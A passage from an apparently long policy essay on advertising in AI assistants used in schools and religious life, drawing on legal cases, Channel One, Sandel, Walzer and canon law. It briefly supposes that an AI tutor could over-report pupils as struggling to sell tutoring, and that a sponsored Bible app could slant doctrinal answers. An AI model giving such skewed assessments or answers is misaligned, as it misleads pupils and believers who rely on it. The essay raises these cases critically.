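The decision let the city protect passengers from advertising but did not oblige it to, and they went on seeing cards for cigarettes and liquor. Douglas thought commercial advertisements could be just as intrusive as political ones, but no passenger had sued over them, so the Court did not rule on them. The case therefore gives some support to an American school district that wants to refuse advertising, but a pupil who wants his district to refuse it can't rely on the case in the same way. The railway earned only $12,000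 a year from the cards and, by Lehman's estimate, carried six to eight thousand people a day, so the city was selling each rider's attention for at most $2 a year.

The captive-audience argument is stronger for schools than for railways. Shaker Heights did not make anyone commute, but the state requires pupils to attend school and, through the school, chooses the software they use. A commuter can also read a book or shut her eyes without penalty, while a pupil who stops reading his AI tutor's reply may get a worse grade. *Captive Audience*, a legal reference entry, treats the right not to hear unwelcome messages as a possible corollary of the right not to profess what one doesn't believe. The Supreme Court announced the latter right in 1943, in a case about pupils and the flag salute.

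The objection to advertising in schools is that a school holds its power to compel pupils for their benefit, but lets a seller use it. Compulsion alone doesn't explain the objection, because pupils must also sit through lessons on quadratic equations. The state can justify those lessons on the grounds that pupils and everyone else gain from their education. It can't easily justify an advertisement for a tutoring service in the same way.

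### Molnar's argument

Alex Molnar, an American education researcher who founded a centre for the study of commercialism in schools in 1998, has developed this complaint the most fully of anyone discussed here. In *The Commercial Transformation of America's Schools*, Molnar and Boninger (2020) argue that advertising to children is immoral anywhere and worse in a school, where it uses the power of the state to serve private interests and compromises teachers' ethical standing. They say it also pushes schools towards what the philosopher John Dewey called "mis-educative" experiences, which stop or distort a person's further growth. Dewey thought education should teach people to examine an impulse before acting on it. In Molnar and Boninger's view, advertisers want people to act without that examination, so advertising in a lesson undermines what the lesson should teach.

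One of their examples shows how an advertiser can borrow a school's authority. In 1998 Coca-Cola offered $10,000 to the high school with the best plan for marketing its discount cards. Greenbrier High School in Evans, Georgia, held a "Coke in Education Day", which about 20 company officials attended. Chemistry pupils analysed the sugar in Coke and home economics pupils baked a Coke cake. The principal suspended a pupil, Mike Cameron, for wearing a Pepsi shirt to a photograph. According to Cameron, she also told him off for potentially costing the school a lot of money. The chemistry may have been sound, but the school also punished a boy for his shirt, which Coca-Cola had no power to do itself.

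The point about state power is the best part of the argument because it applies even to honest advertisements. It applies less directly to private schools, although their pupils can't walk out of lessons either.

I am less convinced that advertising always turns a lesson against its purpose. Molnar and Boninger describe advertising as nonrational appeals, which fits a Coke cake well enough. But a truthful advertisement for a calculator gives its price and functions, and a good teacher could use it to show pupils how sellers choose their words. Whether an advertisement is mis-educative seems to depend on its content and how the teacher uses it. The pupil's objection to being made to watch applies whatever the content or the teacher's use of it.

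### Two minutes a day

From 1989, Channel One broadcast a 12-minute current events programme to schools across the United States, including two minutes of commercials. Schools that signed up received video equipment and in return had to show their pupils the programme every day. Over a 180-day school year, pupils would watch 36 hours of the programme, including six hours of commercials.

Free equipment appeals most to schools that can't afford to buy it. Molnar and Boninger cite a 1993 study that found that schools with high concentrations of poor pupils were almost twice as likely to use Channel One as schools with wealthier pupils. They also cite a 1998 analysis, which Molnar co-wrote, that put the cost of the lost teaching time well above the value of the equipment. Any such estimate depends heavily on what the ten minutes of news replaced, since a school that would have taught current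 events anyway lost little compared with one that cut mathematics.

Another 1993 study found that pupils who watched Channel One were more likely to express materialist values, such as agreeing that "a nice car is more important than school." This is some evidence of harm, but it isn't conclusive. Poorer schools took Channel One more often, so viewers and non-viewers may have differed before either group saw a commercial. The programme also contained news, so simply comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of the commercials.

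Even if the commercials had no effect on anyone's values, the schools would still have promised advertisers an audience and used compulsory attendance to deliver it. The use of the equipment was a real benefit to pupils and could be seen as compensation, but the school accepted it for them, and neither they nor their parents could give up the televisions to avoid the commercials.

Channel One, which has since closed, was not the only network to give schools equipment on condition that pupils spent time with its broadcasts. Viadero (2009), in *Commercialism in Schools*, lists BusRadio as another. BusRadio's passengers were children, but the practice was otherwise close to what Douglas objected to in 1952.

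### When a child knows that it is an advertisement

Molnar and Boninger think nobody can seriously call children rational consumers. That groups six-year-olds with seventeen-year-olds, who differ in how well they can discount an advertisement. To do so, a child has to tell it apart from what surrounds it and understand that somebody paid for it in order to sell something. A six-year-old might learn that the box below the story is called an advert and still take it for a friendly suggestion, in which case a label would do little for him.

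Older pupils are probably better at noticing advertising, but schools shouldn't rely on that. Many of the adults Tang and colleagues tested missed the "Sponsored" link, and there is no obvious reason to expect more of a fourteen-year-old doing homework. Children may also be inclined to believe machines. A coalition statement published by the children's advocacy group Fairplay cites a 2024 experiment in which children trusted a robot over a human. This is weak evidence, because a robot in a laboratory is very different from a homework assistant.

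The case against advertising to young children is much stronger because they can't protect themselves from it, but the argument from captivity doesn't depend on this developmental premise. It also applies to a seventeen-year-old who saw through every commercial but still had to sit through six hours of them a year.

### Rules that schools set for themselves

American educators have been writing guidance on advertising to pupils for almost a century. In 1929 a committee of the National Education Association, a teachers' organisation, surveyed school officials about sponsored materials. It advised schools against letting outsiders run contests, present only one side of a debate, or address a class before the authorities had vetted them. Two guides from the 1950s advised teachers neither to accept free materials uncritically nor to reject them outright. In 1990 educators meeting in Wisconsin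 drew up the Milwaukee Principles, which put the interests of companies below those of pupils, teachers and schools. Several national education groups endorsed the principles.

None of this amounted to a ban, and it doesn't seem to have restrained sellers much. A 1979 survey of 1,250 teachers suggested that about half of US teachers used sponsored materials. Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, evaluated more than 100 such materials in 1995 and found the vast majority highly commercial, educationally trivial or both.

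The advice to vet outsiders beforehand is also the hardest to apply to AI. An official can read a bank's leaflet before it reaches a classroom. A teacher who saw a Channel One commercial knew that every pupil in the room had seen the same one, and she could discuss it with them afterwards. An AI tutor writes a different reply for each pupil, so a teacher may never learn what it recommended to a particular pupil.

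### What school products show pupils now

The main products carry less advertising than this history suggests. In *Fit for Purpose?*, a policy brief on school technology, Boninger and Nichols (2025) examined three popular platforms, Google Workspace for Education, the quiz platform Kahoot! and the mathematics platform Zearn, and concluded that none presents paid advertisements to children. They note in an appendix, however, that pupils do see advertisements when they use school-issued devices to watch YouTube, which Google treats as an "additional service" outside its core education package.

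Google says that it doesn't use the personal information of primary and secondary pupils to target advertisements. Even if that is true, it can still choose advertisements to suit a video. The promise addresses privacy, but a pupil whose teacher sets a video for homework still has to sit through whatever advertisements come with it. The best-documented case of captive advertising in today's classrooms involves ordinary videos rather than chatbots.

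Google's AI assistant, Gemini, is probably free of advertising in schools. In June 2025 Google (2025) announced that it was opening Gemini to all users of its education package, with stricter content policies for those under 18. A launch guide from Google (2025) classes Gemini for Education as a core service, and Google's page on the package says that core services have no advertisements. ChatGPT's Edu accounts have none either. AI tutors that advertise to a whole class are still mostly hypothetical. But a few platforms can't represent the whole market. An industry study of 436 school districts, cited by Boninger and Nichols, found that each district used an average of more than 2,700 different products in the 2023–24 school year.

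Schools also have little control over whether a product that is free of advertising stays that way. Kahoot! and Zearn can both change their terms and treat continued use as agreement. A school that has built its mathematics course around Zearn can't easily stop using it in the middle of the year. Boninger and Nichols want a state body to approve such products before schools adopt them.

A company can promote itself without buying an advertisement. Kahoot! carries quizzes on AI and careers from IBM's SkillsBuild programme. Under this report's definition, they are advertising if IBM paid for the placement to win customers, but not if Kahoot! included them only because it thought them useful. Apple gave 9,000 computers to California schools in 1983, after Steve Jobs lobbied the state legislature for a tax credit for such gifts. Apple now offers a coding curriculum built around a programming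 language geared to its own products.

The name "Gemini" at the top of a pupil's screen is no more an advertisement than a publisher's name on a textbook. It is closer to an advertisement if Google supplies the assistant free or below cost so that pupils will pay for it as adults. That motive would be hard to prove, and pupils would get something useful either way. The branding also seems a lesser wrong than a sponsored card, because it comes with the tool and nobody has paid to insert a separate message into the lesson.

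### A tutor that also judges the work

An AI tutor has a captive audience, as Channel One's television news and the railway did, but it also has information about individual pupils, such as which ones are failing mathematics.

Suppose the fourteen-year-old from the opening example gets six out of ten equations wrong on his school's assistant. The assistant tells him that he needs to practise factorising, and an honest, labelled ad for a tutoring service appears underneath. The tutoring company would probably pay more for that moment than for almost any other, because his school's own software has just told him that he needs help, which he couldn't learn from a billboard. He can't skip the assessment or easily check it, so he is in much the same position as a patient who can't judge his own treatment.

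If advertisers pay more to reach struggling pupils, the maker of the assistant earns more when it finds more of them. It could label slightly too many pupils as "needs practice", or be slow to fix a confusing explanation. Nobody has shown that any company does this, but Boninger and Nichols point out that teachers can't see how Zearn decides that a pupil has mastered a topic, so a school would struggle to rule it out. The risk is greater with essays than with equations, because feedback on writing depends far more on judgement. Google offers Gemini to pupils for feedback on their work.

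Pupils might also change what they write to please the sponsor. They already have reason to tailor their essays to grading software, since the programs many US states use tend to give higher marks for sophisticated language, whatever the quality of the content. A girl writing about sugar and health might leave out her criticism of a soft-drink company if its logo appeared beside the box where she was typing. She would probably be wrong to think the sponsor affected her mark, but Mike Cameron's suspension shows why she might reasonably suspect it.

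A tool that a pupil uses at home by choice is different, because a family that dislikes it can stop using it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for teens* describes a Study Mode that guides pupils step by step instead of giving them the answer, and lets teenagers or their parents set hours when it comes on automatically. Giving up the tool becomes harder if teachers start to set work assuming that every pupil has such help. A Miami teacher whom OpenAI quotes observes that some pupils have nobody at home to ask, and for them the tool may already be close to a necessity.

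### The call for a pause

Some campaigners want to keep AI tutors out of schools for now. Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), published in April with the support of more than 100 organisations, asks for a five-year pause on all generative AI products that pupils use before university. Its reasons mainly concern learning, mental health, privacy and relations between pupils and teachers. Its list of issues for governments to address during the pause includes advertising, and it calls for policies to "eliminate any advertising or marketing". Boninger was one of the statement's five authors, so it is not independent of her policy brief.

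*AI Companies Are Preying on Under-Resourced Schools, Students Say* (Williams, 2026) reports that pupils have also complained, saying that companies are luring poorer schools into spending scarce money on AI while they are chronically short of staff. In October 2026, pupils from LaGuardia High School in New York rallied for a freeze on the technology. The situation resembles Channel One, except that Channel One gave poor schools equipment and these schools are paying. Fairplay adds that schools with fewer resources are more likely to have to rely on AI tutors, while pupils elsewhere have human teachers. If that is right, any advertising that enters AI tutors will reach poorer pupils most.

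A five-year pause is excessive as an answer to advertising alone, so it has to be justified on its other grounds. A school could keep the tutor and forbid advertising in the tools it assigns, and the experiments with study assistants found some models that never promoted a sponsor. Fairplay also claims that some parents who asked to keep their children off these products were refused or faced retaliation. Where that happens, parents cannot opt out on their children's behalf.

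### Brands on the scoreboard

An obvious reply is that schools are already full of brands, so a school that has sold space on its scoreboard to a soft-drink company can hardly object to an advertisement below the homework. Molnar's research unit tracked seven kinds of commercial activity in American schools between 1998 and 2016, including exclusive contracts for selling a company's products, rewards for collecting labels, and logos on scoreboards, rooftops and textbooks.

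Some of these brands aren't advertising in the sense used here, because nobody pays pupils to wear popular trainers, and pupils would see the same trainers in the street. A critic can consistently object to the paid ones too, as Molnar does. A practice can be common and still be unacceptable, but it is unfair to single out AI for a common practice.

Captivity comes in degrees. A boy can watch a whole basketball match without reading the sponsor's name on the scoreboard, and in many schools he doesn't have to attend the match. He has to be in the classroom, where he can ignore a poster on the wall but not a product named in the explanation he has to learn from. A labelled card below the explanation falls in between. He can look away from it about as easily as from the poster, unless it is matched to the mistake he has just made. The objection to the scoreboard sponsor is real but slight, and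 a school can accept one without having to accept a sponsor in the lesson, just as a newspaper can sell a page to a bank without letting the bank write the financial news.

### Students who are adults

The case of university students helps test how much the argument depends on pupils being children. The law doesn't require university students to attend, and they can recognise an advertisement as well as anyone. The companies' rules also treat them differently. Google's promise about personal information refers to primary and secondary pupils, and by default Google places no age restrictions on university accounts.

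The passengers in Shaker Heights were mostly adults, and gullibility was not the reason they were considered captive. A student who has paid for a degree and needs the credits can be captive by practical necessity. Whether she is depends on what she would have to give up to avoid the advertising, which can differ between two assignments on the same course.

In the earlier example, a lecturer sets work on ChatGPT when the university hasn't bought accounts. If the task is to get criticism of a draft essay, a student can open a Temporary Chat, where OpenAI shows no advertisements. If she gets the same criticism there, the advertising is an inconvenience she can avoid with a couple of clicks.

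Suppose the assignment is to make a poster with ChatGPT's image generator. OpenAI is testing advertisements that appear while the user waits for an image and vanish when it is ready. Free users can switch advertising off, but they may then lose access to image generation. If so, a student who wants to use her existing account without advertisements has to pay for a subscription or risk her mark. She is still captive, but less so than a pupil, because she chose the course and can argue with the lecturer as an adult. The lecturer could also spare her this choice at no cost by accepting a poster made with any other tool.

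## A change of purpose: advertising in religious life

The man whose father has died can phone the priest or look through the psalms himself, so he is not captive in the way a pupil is. Nobody has deceived him, because the card advertising memorial stones below the parish assistant's answer is plainly marked. The charge of divided loyalty is also weak, since the parish never offered him advice on stones. Any remaining objection must concern the conversation itself, which began as a request for help with a funeral and also became a chance to sell him something.

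The claim is that selling can change a practice even if nobody lies to the people in it or forces them to take part. Philosophers have mostly debated this about the sale of things like kidneys and votes. Advertising differs slightly because the parish is selling advertisers access to someone who has come to it about a death, rather than selling prayers.

### Sandel and Walzer

In his Oxford lectures *What Money Can't Buy*, the political philosopher Sandel (1998) distinguished two objections to markets that people often confuse. If a peasant sells a kidney to feed his starving family, we may object that poverty forced him, but this objection disappears in a society where everyone has enough. We may also object that selling a kidney degrades the human body, which would apply to rich sellers too. Sandel calls this second objection the argument from corruption. In his 2012 book of the same title,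 he describes corrupting a practice as treating it by "a lower mode of valuation than is appropriate to it". Wells (2014) quotes and attacks this definition in *Review of Michael Sandel's What money can't buy*.

His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Some goods and practices have a proper way of being valued, which depends on what they are for.
2. Buying and selling brings its own way of valuing things, as sources of profit or use.
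3. Where the two conflict, the market's way of valuing can crowd out the other.
4. People then lose something worth having, even if they all agreed to the deal on fair terms.

The first step commits Sandel to a view of what each practice is for, as he accepts in a lecture (Hoffmann and Sandel, 2005). Such a view is awkward for baseball but much less so for a funeral, because most people, religious or not, would agree that a funeral is for honouring the dead and comforting the living.

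The third step is partly a claim about psychology, and there is little evidence for it in religious settings. According to a review of Sandel's book in Law & Liberty, he uses studies suggesting that people may lose some of their motivation for a worthwhile activity when offered money to do it. But the mourner sees a card and isn't offered money, so those studies don't show that a card beside a psalm makes anyone pray less or grieve differently.

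In *Are We Still a Commonwealth?*, Sandel (2004) himself applied the argument to advertising. He discussed a plan to print the Spider-Man logo on the bases in major-league baseball stadiums, which the league dropped after fans protested, and police cars that cities could buy for a dollar each if they accepted advertising all over them. He thought it worse to sell naming rights to state parks than to airport luggage carousels, because parks teach citizens to see themselves as trustees for later generations. A church is much closer to the park by that measure, since it also exists partly to shape the people who use it.

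Another of his examples shows why the type of advertising matters. He used to assume that a shop's manager chose the books on the front table because they were interesting, until he learned that publishers paid for the space. Customers who know this can infer very little about a book from its place on the table. If a parish assistant named a stonemason for money, all its recommendations would become similarly uninformative. The card below the answer does less damage, because the psalm is still as well chosen.

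Sandel's 2005 lecture distinguishes goods that money destroys, such as friendship, from goods that work just as well when bought, such as a kidney. It places other goods in between, such as the apologies that a company in Tianjin delivered on its customers' behalf for a fee. A psalm is more like the kidney, since it comforts the man no matter who paid for the software. But if a sponsor had paid for a line of condolence in the assistant's answer, that would be closer to the hired apology, and he might reasonably feel that nobody had offered him condolences.

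Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) argues that a community's shared understanding of a good, rather than the good's true purpose, settles how people should obtain it. Office, honour and love therefore each have their own norms, and money is acceptable in its own sphere but causes injustice when it intrudes on the others. A passage reproduced in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015) lists simony, the sale of spiritual things, with prostitution and bribery as words for the sale of goods that, on certain understandings of their meaning, "ought never to be sold or purchased."

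Stonemasons are entitled to sell gravestones, so Walzer's argument applies to the card only if the man's attention at that moment belongs to the sphere of worship and care. This is plausible, because he gave the parish his attention in order to bury his father. But if parishioners came to see sponsors in the assistant as normal, Walzer would have little to object to. Sandel could still say that the parish had changed for the worse.

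### Whether the meaning is only a convention

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, the most prominent critics of this way of thinking, call such arguments "semiotic objections" because they rest on what a sale communicates. They distinguish three complaints: that selling something treats it as a mere commodity, that the sale sends a disrespectful signal whatever the seller's attitude, and that money makes a close relationship impersonal. People could make all three about the card.

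Brennan's summary for Bleeding Heart Libertarians compares the meaning of a sale to that of the word "cat", which could have been different. If these meanings are conventions, we can ask what harm they do. Where people regard anaesthetics as contempt for God's will, the sick suffer needless pain, and where they regard life insurance as profiting from death, widows and orphans are left to charity. Brennan and Jaworski conclude that when a market does good and the only objection is to what it expresses, people should change the convention or, failing that, ignore it. They exclude markets that exploit people or violate their rights, and according to the review of *Markets without Limits* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they also accept regulation that protects third parties.

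Religious history gives them good examples. Payment for a place in worship has seemed generous, ordinary or shabby, depending on the time and place. Many synagogues auction honours such as being called up to the Torah reading, and congregants treat the winning bid as a gift to the community. In the nineteenth century many churches in Britain and America rented out their pews, which most Christians would now find distasteful.

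Their own test only weakly supports the card, however. A ban on selling kidneys may lead to deaths, which is why Brennan and Jaworski think a squeamish convention about the body is immoral. A parish that turns down the stonemason loses a small fee, which it could try to raise from its members. The lost fee would give little reason to abandon the convention against such advertising unless the money mattered a good deal to the parish, perhaps because it kept the assistant running.

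Layman (2016), in *Expressive Objections to Markets*, agrees that symbolism alone is a poor reason to condemn a sale, but argues that many symbolic objections to markets are about the attitude people act on. Someone who tells a cruel joke about his mother disrespects her even in a culture that admires such jokes. Similarly, a parish that sells advertising space beside questions about funerals is acting on the idea that a bereavement makes someone a good sales prospect, whatever the congregation thinks of sponsorship. Layman shows only that Brennan and Jaworski haven't refuted such objections, not that any particular one succeeds, so the parish's critics still have to show that its attitude is wrong.

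Jonker discusses a proposal by the philosopher Booth that anyone who accepts a market price for something communicates, regardless of convention, that it can be compared with other goods. Suppose the parish charged $20 a month for an advertising card beside questions about Mass times and $200 for one beside questions about funerals. Parishioners would not need a theory of symbols to see that the parish was charging more to advertise to people asking about funerals.

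An argument in Sparks's *Can’t Buy Me Love* applies better to sponsored recommendations. Admiration and gratitude exist only as responses to certain reasons, so money can buy only an imitation of them. Sparks gives the example of Brennan and Jaworski, who sold places in the acknowledgements of their own book. He realised that a bought acknowledgement was not the kind he would want. A priest who recommends a stonemason for treating other families kindly is also responding to reasons. If the parish names whichever stonemason pays, it is offering something different, even if it still calls it a recommendation. Sparks adds that the bought version isn't always worse.

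Believers can also reject the premise that religious meanings are human inventions. A Catholic who thinks that Christ instituted the sacraments won't regard their meaning as a convention to be revised when it becomes expensive. *Revisiting the Moral Limits of Markets* takes this line, arguing for an "open take" on the debate that allows for a transcendent realm. The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who share the belief, and it is a much stronger argument for protecting sacraments than for protecting chatbots.

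The most damaging criticism of Sandel is that his argument doesn't show where to limit markets. Debra Satz, replying to him in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, agrees that markets shape a culture but finds that worries about corruption offer little guidance on where markets belong. Wells suspects that Sandel's limits are just the ones he grew up with, since Sandel tolerates billboards around a baseball field but not logos on the bases. Sandel (2013) does say that we have to work out which feelings of repugnance are prejudice and which reflect something important. But Wells's suspicion also applies to anyone who accepts advertising in a printed parish bulletin and rejects it in a parish chatbot, unless they have a reason besides the chatbot being new.

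*Impure Semiotic Objections to Markets* argues in its abstract that the most compelling objections are those in which the message causes or involves some separate wrong. In the mourner's case, the separate wrong would be that the parish broke the terms on which it invited his question. It asked him to come as a bereaved parishioner and then treated him partly as a customer. This makes the objection stronger but less independent of the earlier argument about what institutions owe to people who rely on them.

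### What religious traditions say about commerce

Christian discussions of the subject usually begin with the temple in Jerusalem, where Jesus drove out those buying and selling. In Mark's Gospel he accuses them of making it a den of robbers, which could be a complaint about cheating. In John's he tells the dove sellers to stop making his Father's house a marketplace, which covers honest traders too. The traders were useful, because pilgrims needed animals to sacrifice and the right coins for the temple tax. If John's version sets the standard, a card for memorial stones isn't acceptable just because mourners need stones. Southern Nazarene University's *Commercialism running amok in the Church* goes further, saying that even a good end, such as paying for a church building, can't justify commercialism.

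Simony is named after Simon, a sorcerer in the Acts of the Apostles. In the passage quoted by Grace to You, he sees people receive the Holy Spirit when the apostles lay hands on them, and offers money for the same power. Peter rebukes him for thinking he could buy God's gift. The card is not simony, because a memorial stone is not a spiritual gift. The ban on simony would apply if an assistant offered absolution or a sacrament for a fee. According to the Jesuit magazine America, church spokesmen took a similar view when people resold scarce tickets to papal Masses in New York and Washington. They thought that nobody should buy or sell access to a religious rite.

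The sale of indulgences is a closer precedent for selling to the grieving. According to *The Sale of Indulgences*, in Schaff's church history, an indulgence originally released a person from some of the works a priest had imposed as penance. By the early sixteenth century, according to Christianity Today's *Selling Forgiveness* (1987), bereaved relatives could pay to get a loved one out of Purgatory. Both accounts are Protestant, but the Catholic Church itself abolished fees for indulgences later that century. The stonemason makes no promises about the afterlife, but an assistant's wording could still play on the same feelings, for instance by suggesting that a fine stone is the last thing a son can do for his father.

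Catholic canon law has two rules that bear on the card. Canon 947 forbids even the appearance of trade in the offerings people make for Masses. The offerings themselves are lawful, so the rule is about how a payment looks, which Brennan and Jaworski consider a weak basis for objecting. Canon 1210 allows in a sacred place only what serves worship, piety or religion, and forbids whatever doesn't fit the holiness of the place, although the bishop can permit other uses in individual cases. A sponsor's banner above the altar would clearly break this rule. But canon law defines a sacred place as a site that the Church has dedicated or blessed for worship or burial. A website isn't one, so the canon doesn't cover the parish assistant, even when a parishioner uses it inside the church.

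The Vatican's *Ethics in Advertising* (1997), from the Pontifical Council for Social Communications, is more permissive about commerce than these canons might suggest. It treats advertising as neither good nor evil in itself and judges it by truthfulness, human dignity and social responsibility. It allows religious bodies to advertise and advertisers to use religious themes tastefully, but not to exploit religion or treat it flippantly. An honest card for memorial stones would probably meet these standards. However, the document deals mainly with the content and methods of advertising, and it was written before AI assistants could answer a mourner's questions.

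Islamic sources separate trade from prayer mainly by time and place. The Quran treats trade as honourable but tells believers to leave it when they hear the call to Friday prayer, and to go out and seek God's bounty once the prayer is over (62:9–10). A hadith in al-Tirmidhi's collection tells Muslims who see someone buying or selling in a mosque to wish him no profit, though al-Tirmidhi notes that some scholars permitted buying and selling there. On this view, a mosque's AI assistant might show a grocer's advertisement beside a question about parking, but not during the Friday prayer or beside a question about how to pray.

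A warning in the Mishnah, the early rabbinic law code, is more about the teacher. In Avot 4:5, Rabbi Zadok warns against making the words of Torah a crown for one's own glory or a spade to dig with. Jewish authorities have long disagreed about whether this rules out paying scholars, and most communities do pay their rabbis. The warning would apply more clearly to an app that answered questions about Jewish law to gather an audience for advertisers, because the app would be using the teaching as a tool for making money.

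These norms mostly apply within each religious community. A believer can appeal to them when complaining to a priest or a synagogue board, but they give an atheist no reason to object, and the limits on state regulation of religion keep governments from simply enforcing them. They also conflict with each other. Still, a striking number of them restrict honest trade, and not only fraud, when it comes too close to worship.

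### The parish bulletin

Many Catholic parishes in the United States hand out a weekly bulletin with small advertisements on its back pages for plumbers, dentists and restaurants. Funeral homes also advertise there regularly. Often a specialist publisher prints the bulletin free of charge and keeps the advertising revenue. Few parishioners seem to mind. If a funeral home can advertise in the bulletin, it seems unfair to object when a stonemason advertises in the parish's AI assistant.

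Believers have good reasons to accept advertising in the bulletin. The advertisements pay for something everyone uses, and they are printed apart from the prayers and the pastor's letter. The businesses are local, and some belong to parishioners, so their payments look partly like support for the parish. Everyone gets the same page, so the priest knows what his parishioners have seen and can remove an advertiser who embarrasses him. According to a defence of naming rights published by the Hoover Institution, reputation already keeps institutions from accepting unsuitable names. This is probably true in a parish where people know each other.

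It is harder to say how far believers accept the advertising in the bulletin. The main evidence is that the practice has lasted, which could mean that parishioners approve of it, or that they never read the back page or don't think it is worth a quarrel with the priest.

US tax law distinguishes thanking a sponsor from advertising for one. Under section 513(i), a church or charity owes no tax on a sponsor's payment if the sponsor gets no substantial benefit in return beyond an acknowledgement of its name, logo or products. "Hill Memorials, 12 Mill Street, supports this parish" would be an acknowledgement. The message becomes advertising if it gives prices, praises the product, endorses it or urges people to buy. The exemption doesn't cover regular printed publications that aren't tied to a particular event, so a weekly bulletin falls under the general rules on unrelated business income. Those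 rules have their own exceptions, such as when volunteers do nearly all the work. A church may still print a message that counts as advertising, but it may have to pay tax on the income.

The distinction is useful, but a chatbot could easily blur it. A printer reproduces the stonemason's line exactly, while a language model with the same line in its system prompt might describe Hill Memorials to the mourner as a trusted local firm, and the word "trusted" would turn the acknowledgement into an endorsement. The tax rule also depends on the wording and not on when someone reads it, so a bare logo could count as an acknowledgement even if it appeared only to people who had mentioned a death.

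That moment is the main difference between the bulletin and the assistant. The man has seen the funeral home's advertisement every Sunday for years, since before his father fell ill, and it did not appear because of anything he said. The assistant shows him the stonemason's card in response to his question about the funeral. This can happen without anyone passing on his name, or the parish tracking his phone to know that he is at church. But he has told his parish about a death, and the reply was partly a sales pitch. This answers Wells's suspicion, because the same objection would apply to a very old technology. Many people who accept the bulletin would find it distasteful if a parish secretary handed a stonemason's leaflet to everyone who came in to arrange a funeral, and took a fee for each one.

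The acceptance should therefore extend to some uses of the assistant. A fixed list of local supporters, shown to everyone on the opening page, is similar to a printed bulletin, and so is a labelled card beside a question about hiring the parish hall. The acceptance extends poorly to questions about grief, sin or prayer. Suppose a woman asks whether she has to confess a gambling debt, and a card for a debt adviser appears under the answer. She may well need an adviser, but she asked in order to examine her conscience, and next time she might think about what her question will bring up before asking. A priest who wanted to help would suggest an adviser without taking money for it, and the assistant could do the same.

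OpenAI bars advertisements from ChatGPT conversations about grief, which makes it stricter on this point than the canons. A parish that builds its own assistant has to write such a rule itself.

### Who owns the faith chatbots

Most believers who consult a machine about religion probably use a general assistant such as ChatGPT or a company's app rather than one supplied by their parish. Magisterium AI, which answers questions from Catholic documents and cites them, belongs to the technology company Longbeard and has free and paid versions. Text With Jesus, made by Catloaf Software, lets users exchange messages with simulated biblical figures and sells a premium subscription. The Catholic prayer app Hallow also relies on subscriptions and has raised venture capital. By contrast, YouVersion's Bible app, made by the Oklahoma-based evangelical church Life.Church, is free and funded largely by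 donations.

Advertising is only one way to fund religious apps, and its share of the market is hard to establish. Private companies rarely publish their accounts, and a small developer can add advertisements to a free app through an advertising network without choosing the advertisers. Subscriptions remove the need for advertisers, but a company that charges by the month still has a commercial interest in users coming back. A priest, by contrast, might hope that a grieving man would soon rely less on him and more on friends.

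Ownership also affects which arguments apply. The argument based on what institutions owe people is weak against a start-up that sells simulated conversations with Jesus. Sandel could still say that the app degrades prayer, with or without advertisements. Walzer would want to know how believers understand the app, which some of them no doubt see as a game.

Religious leaders have said a lot about AI recently, but little about advertising. *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), the Vatican's main statement on AI, was issued by its departments for doctrine and for culture and education. It says that nobody should misrepresent AI as a person, warns against putting technology in the place of God, and expresses concern about the power of the few companies that control the main systems. The warning about misrepresentation poses a problem for any app that speaks as Jesus, though its makers can reply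 that users know it is a simulation. The document has no rule on whether a parish may accept a sponsor for its assistant. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because AI raises new questions about human dignity, justice and labour. A priest deciding what to do about the stonemason's card still has to work it out from much older rules.

### Goods, donations and doctrine

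The stonemason sells goods, but people also pay to spread beliefs and causes, and religious institutions often do this themselves. When the mourner goes to a diocese's assistant and it explains the Catholic view of the resurrection, that is not advertising, because nobody has paid for the explanation to appear. The same is true when a parish uses its own assistant to ask for help with the roof.

An appeal for money can be a problem even without an outside sponsor. Suppose a man asks his parish's AI assistant how to pray for his dead father, and it replies with a button for a $10 candle. No outside seller is involved, but the reply makes the prayer look like a purchase. The Catholic Church treats that appearance as a serious matter where Masses are concerned (canon 947). It would be better for the assistant to answer the question fully and for the parish to offer candles on another page, without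 suggesting that a larger gift does the dead more good.

Outside causes may also pay to advertise. A hospice charity might pay to appear under questions about dying, but many parishes would have mentioned it for free, so this case is much like the blood-pressure reminder.

Paying to influence doctrine is more troubling than paying to advertise memorial stones. A wealthy lay movement might pay the maker of a Bible app to favour its own reading of the passages on divorce. A woman whose marriage has broken down might then ask what her church teaches and get the movement's answer in the app's usual calm voice. She couldn't return it like a faulty product or easily compare it with a rival, and she might act on it for the rest of her life. The card for memorial stones left the psalm unchanged, but this sponsor would have bought part of the teaching itself, which is much closer to what Simon tried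 to do.

A label would help her, but it would have to say who paid and which part of the answer they paid for. Even then, a church that endorsed the app would have trouble explaining why its teaching on divorce had a sponsor. The problem is harder in traditions without a central authority, where several readings may be respectable and the movement could say it was only paying to have its own heard.

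## Confidences used for selling: health, student and religious data

The woman who asked her parish's assistant whether she had to confess a gambling debt may never have mentioned the debt to anyone else. The parish would leak her confidence if it gave her name to the debt adviser, but it can show her the adviser's card below the answer without doing so. The parish's own software reads her question and picks the card, so nobody else learns that she gambles.

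She could still complain that she brought up the debt to get help with her conscience, and the parish used it to decide what to sell her. A leak does harm through the people who find out, such as a husband or an employer, and better security can prevent it. Security would not address her complaint, because she told the parish about the debt willingly and objects to how it used the information.

Using what people say to sell them things isn't always wrong. A man who tells a shoe shop assistant that his feet hurt expects her to fetch a wider pair. Any account of the harm has to explain why using what someone tells their parish to sell them things is different.

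### One sentence, four listeners

The best-known explanation is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) took Walzer's idea that each sphere of life has its own norms and applied it to information. To describe a flow, one must specify who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it is shared.

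*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) gives a medical example. Patients accept that their doctor may share their records with a specialist, but they would be shocked if she sold them to a marketing company. The two cases differ only in who receives the records and under what conditions.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis attacks the theory in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), but he begins by describing how to apply it. The first step is to find the most similar familiar setting and compare the new flow with its norms. A flow that departs from them is suspect, but it may still be justified. The second step is to ask whether the flow serves general moral and political values, or the purposes of the setting itself. A blood-pressure reminder that a charity has paid for might pass this step, because it helps the hospital do its job.

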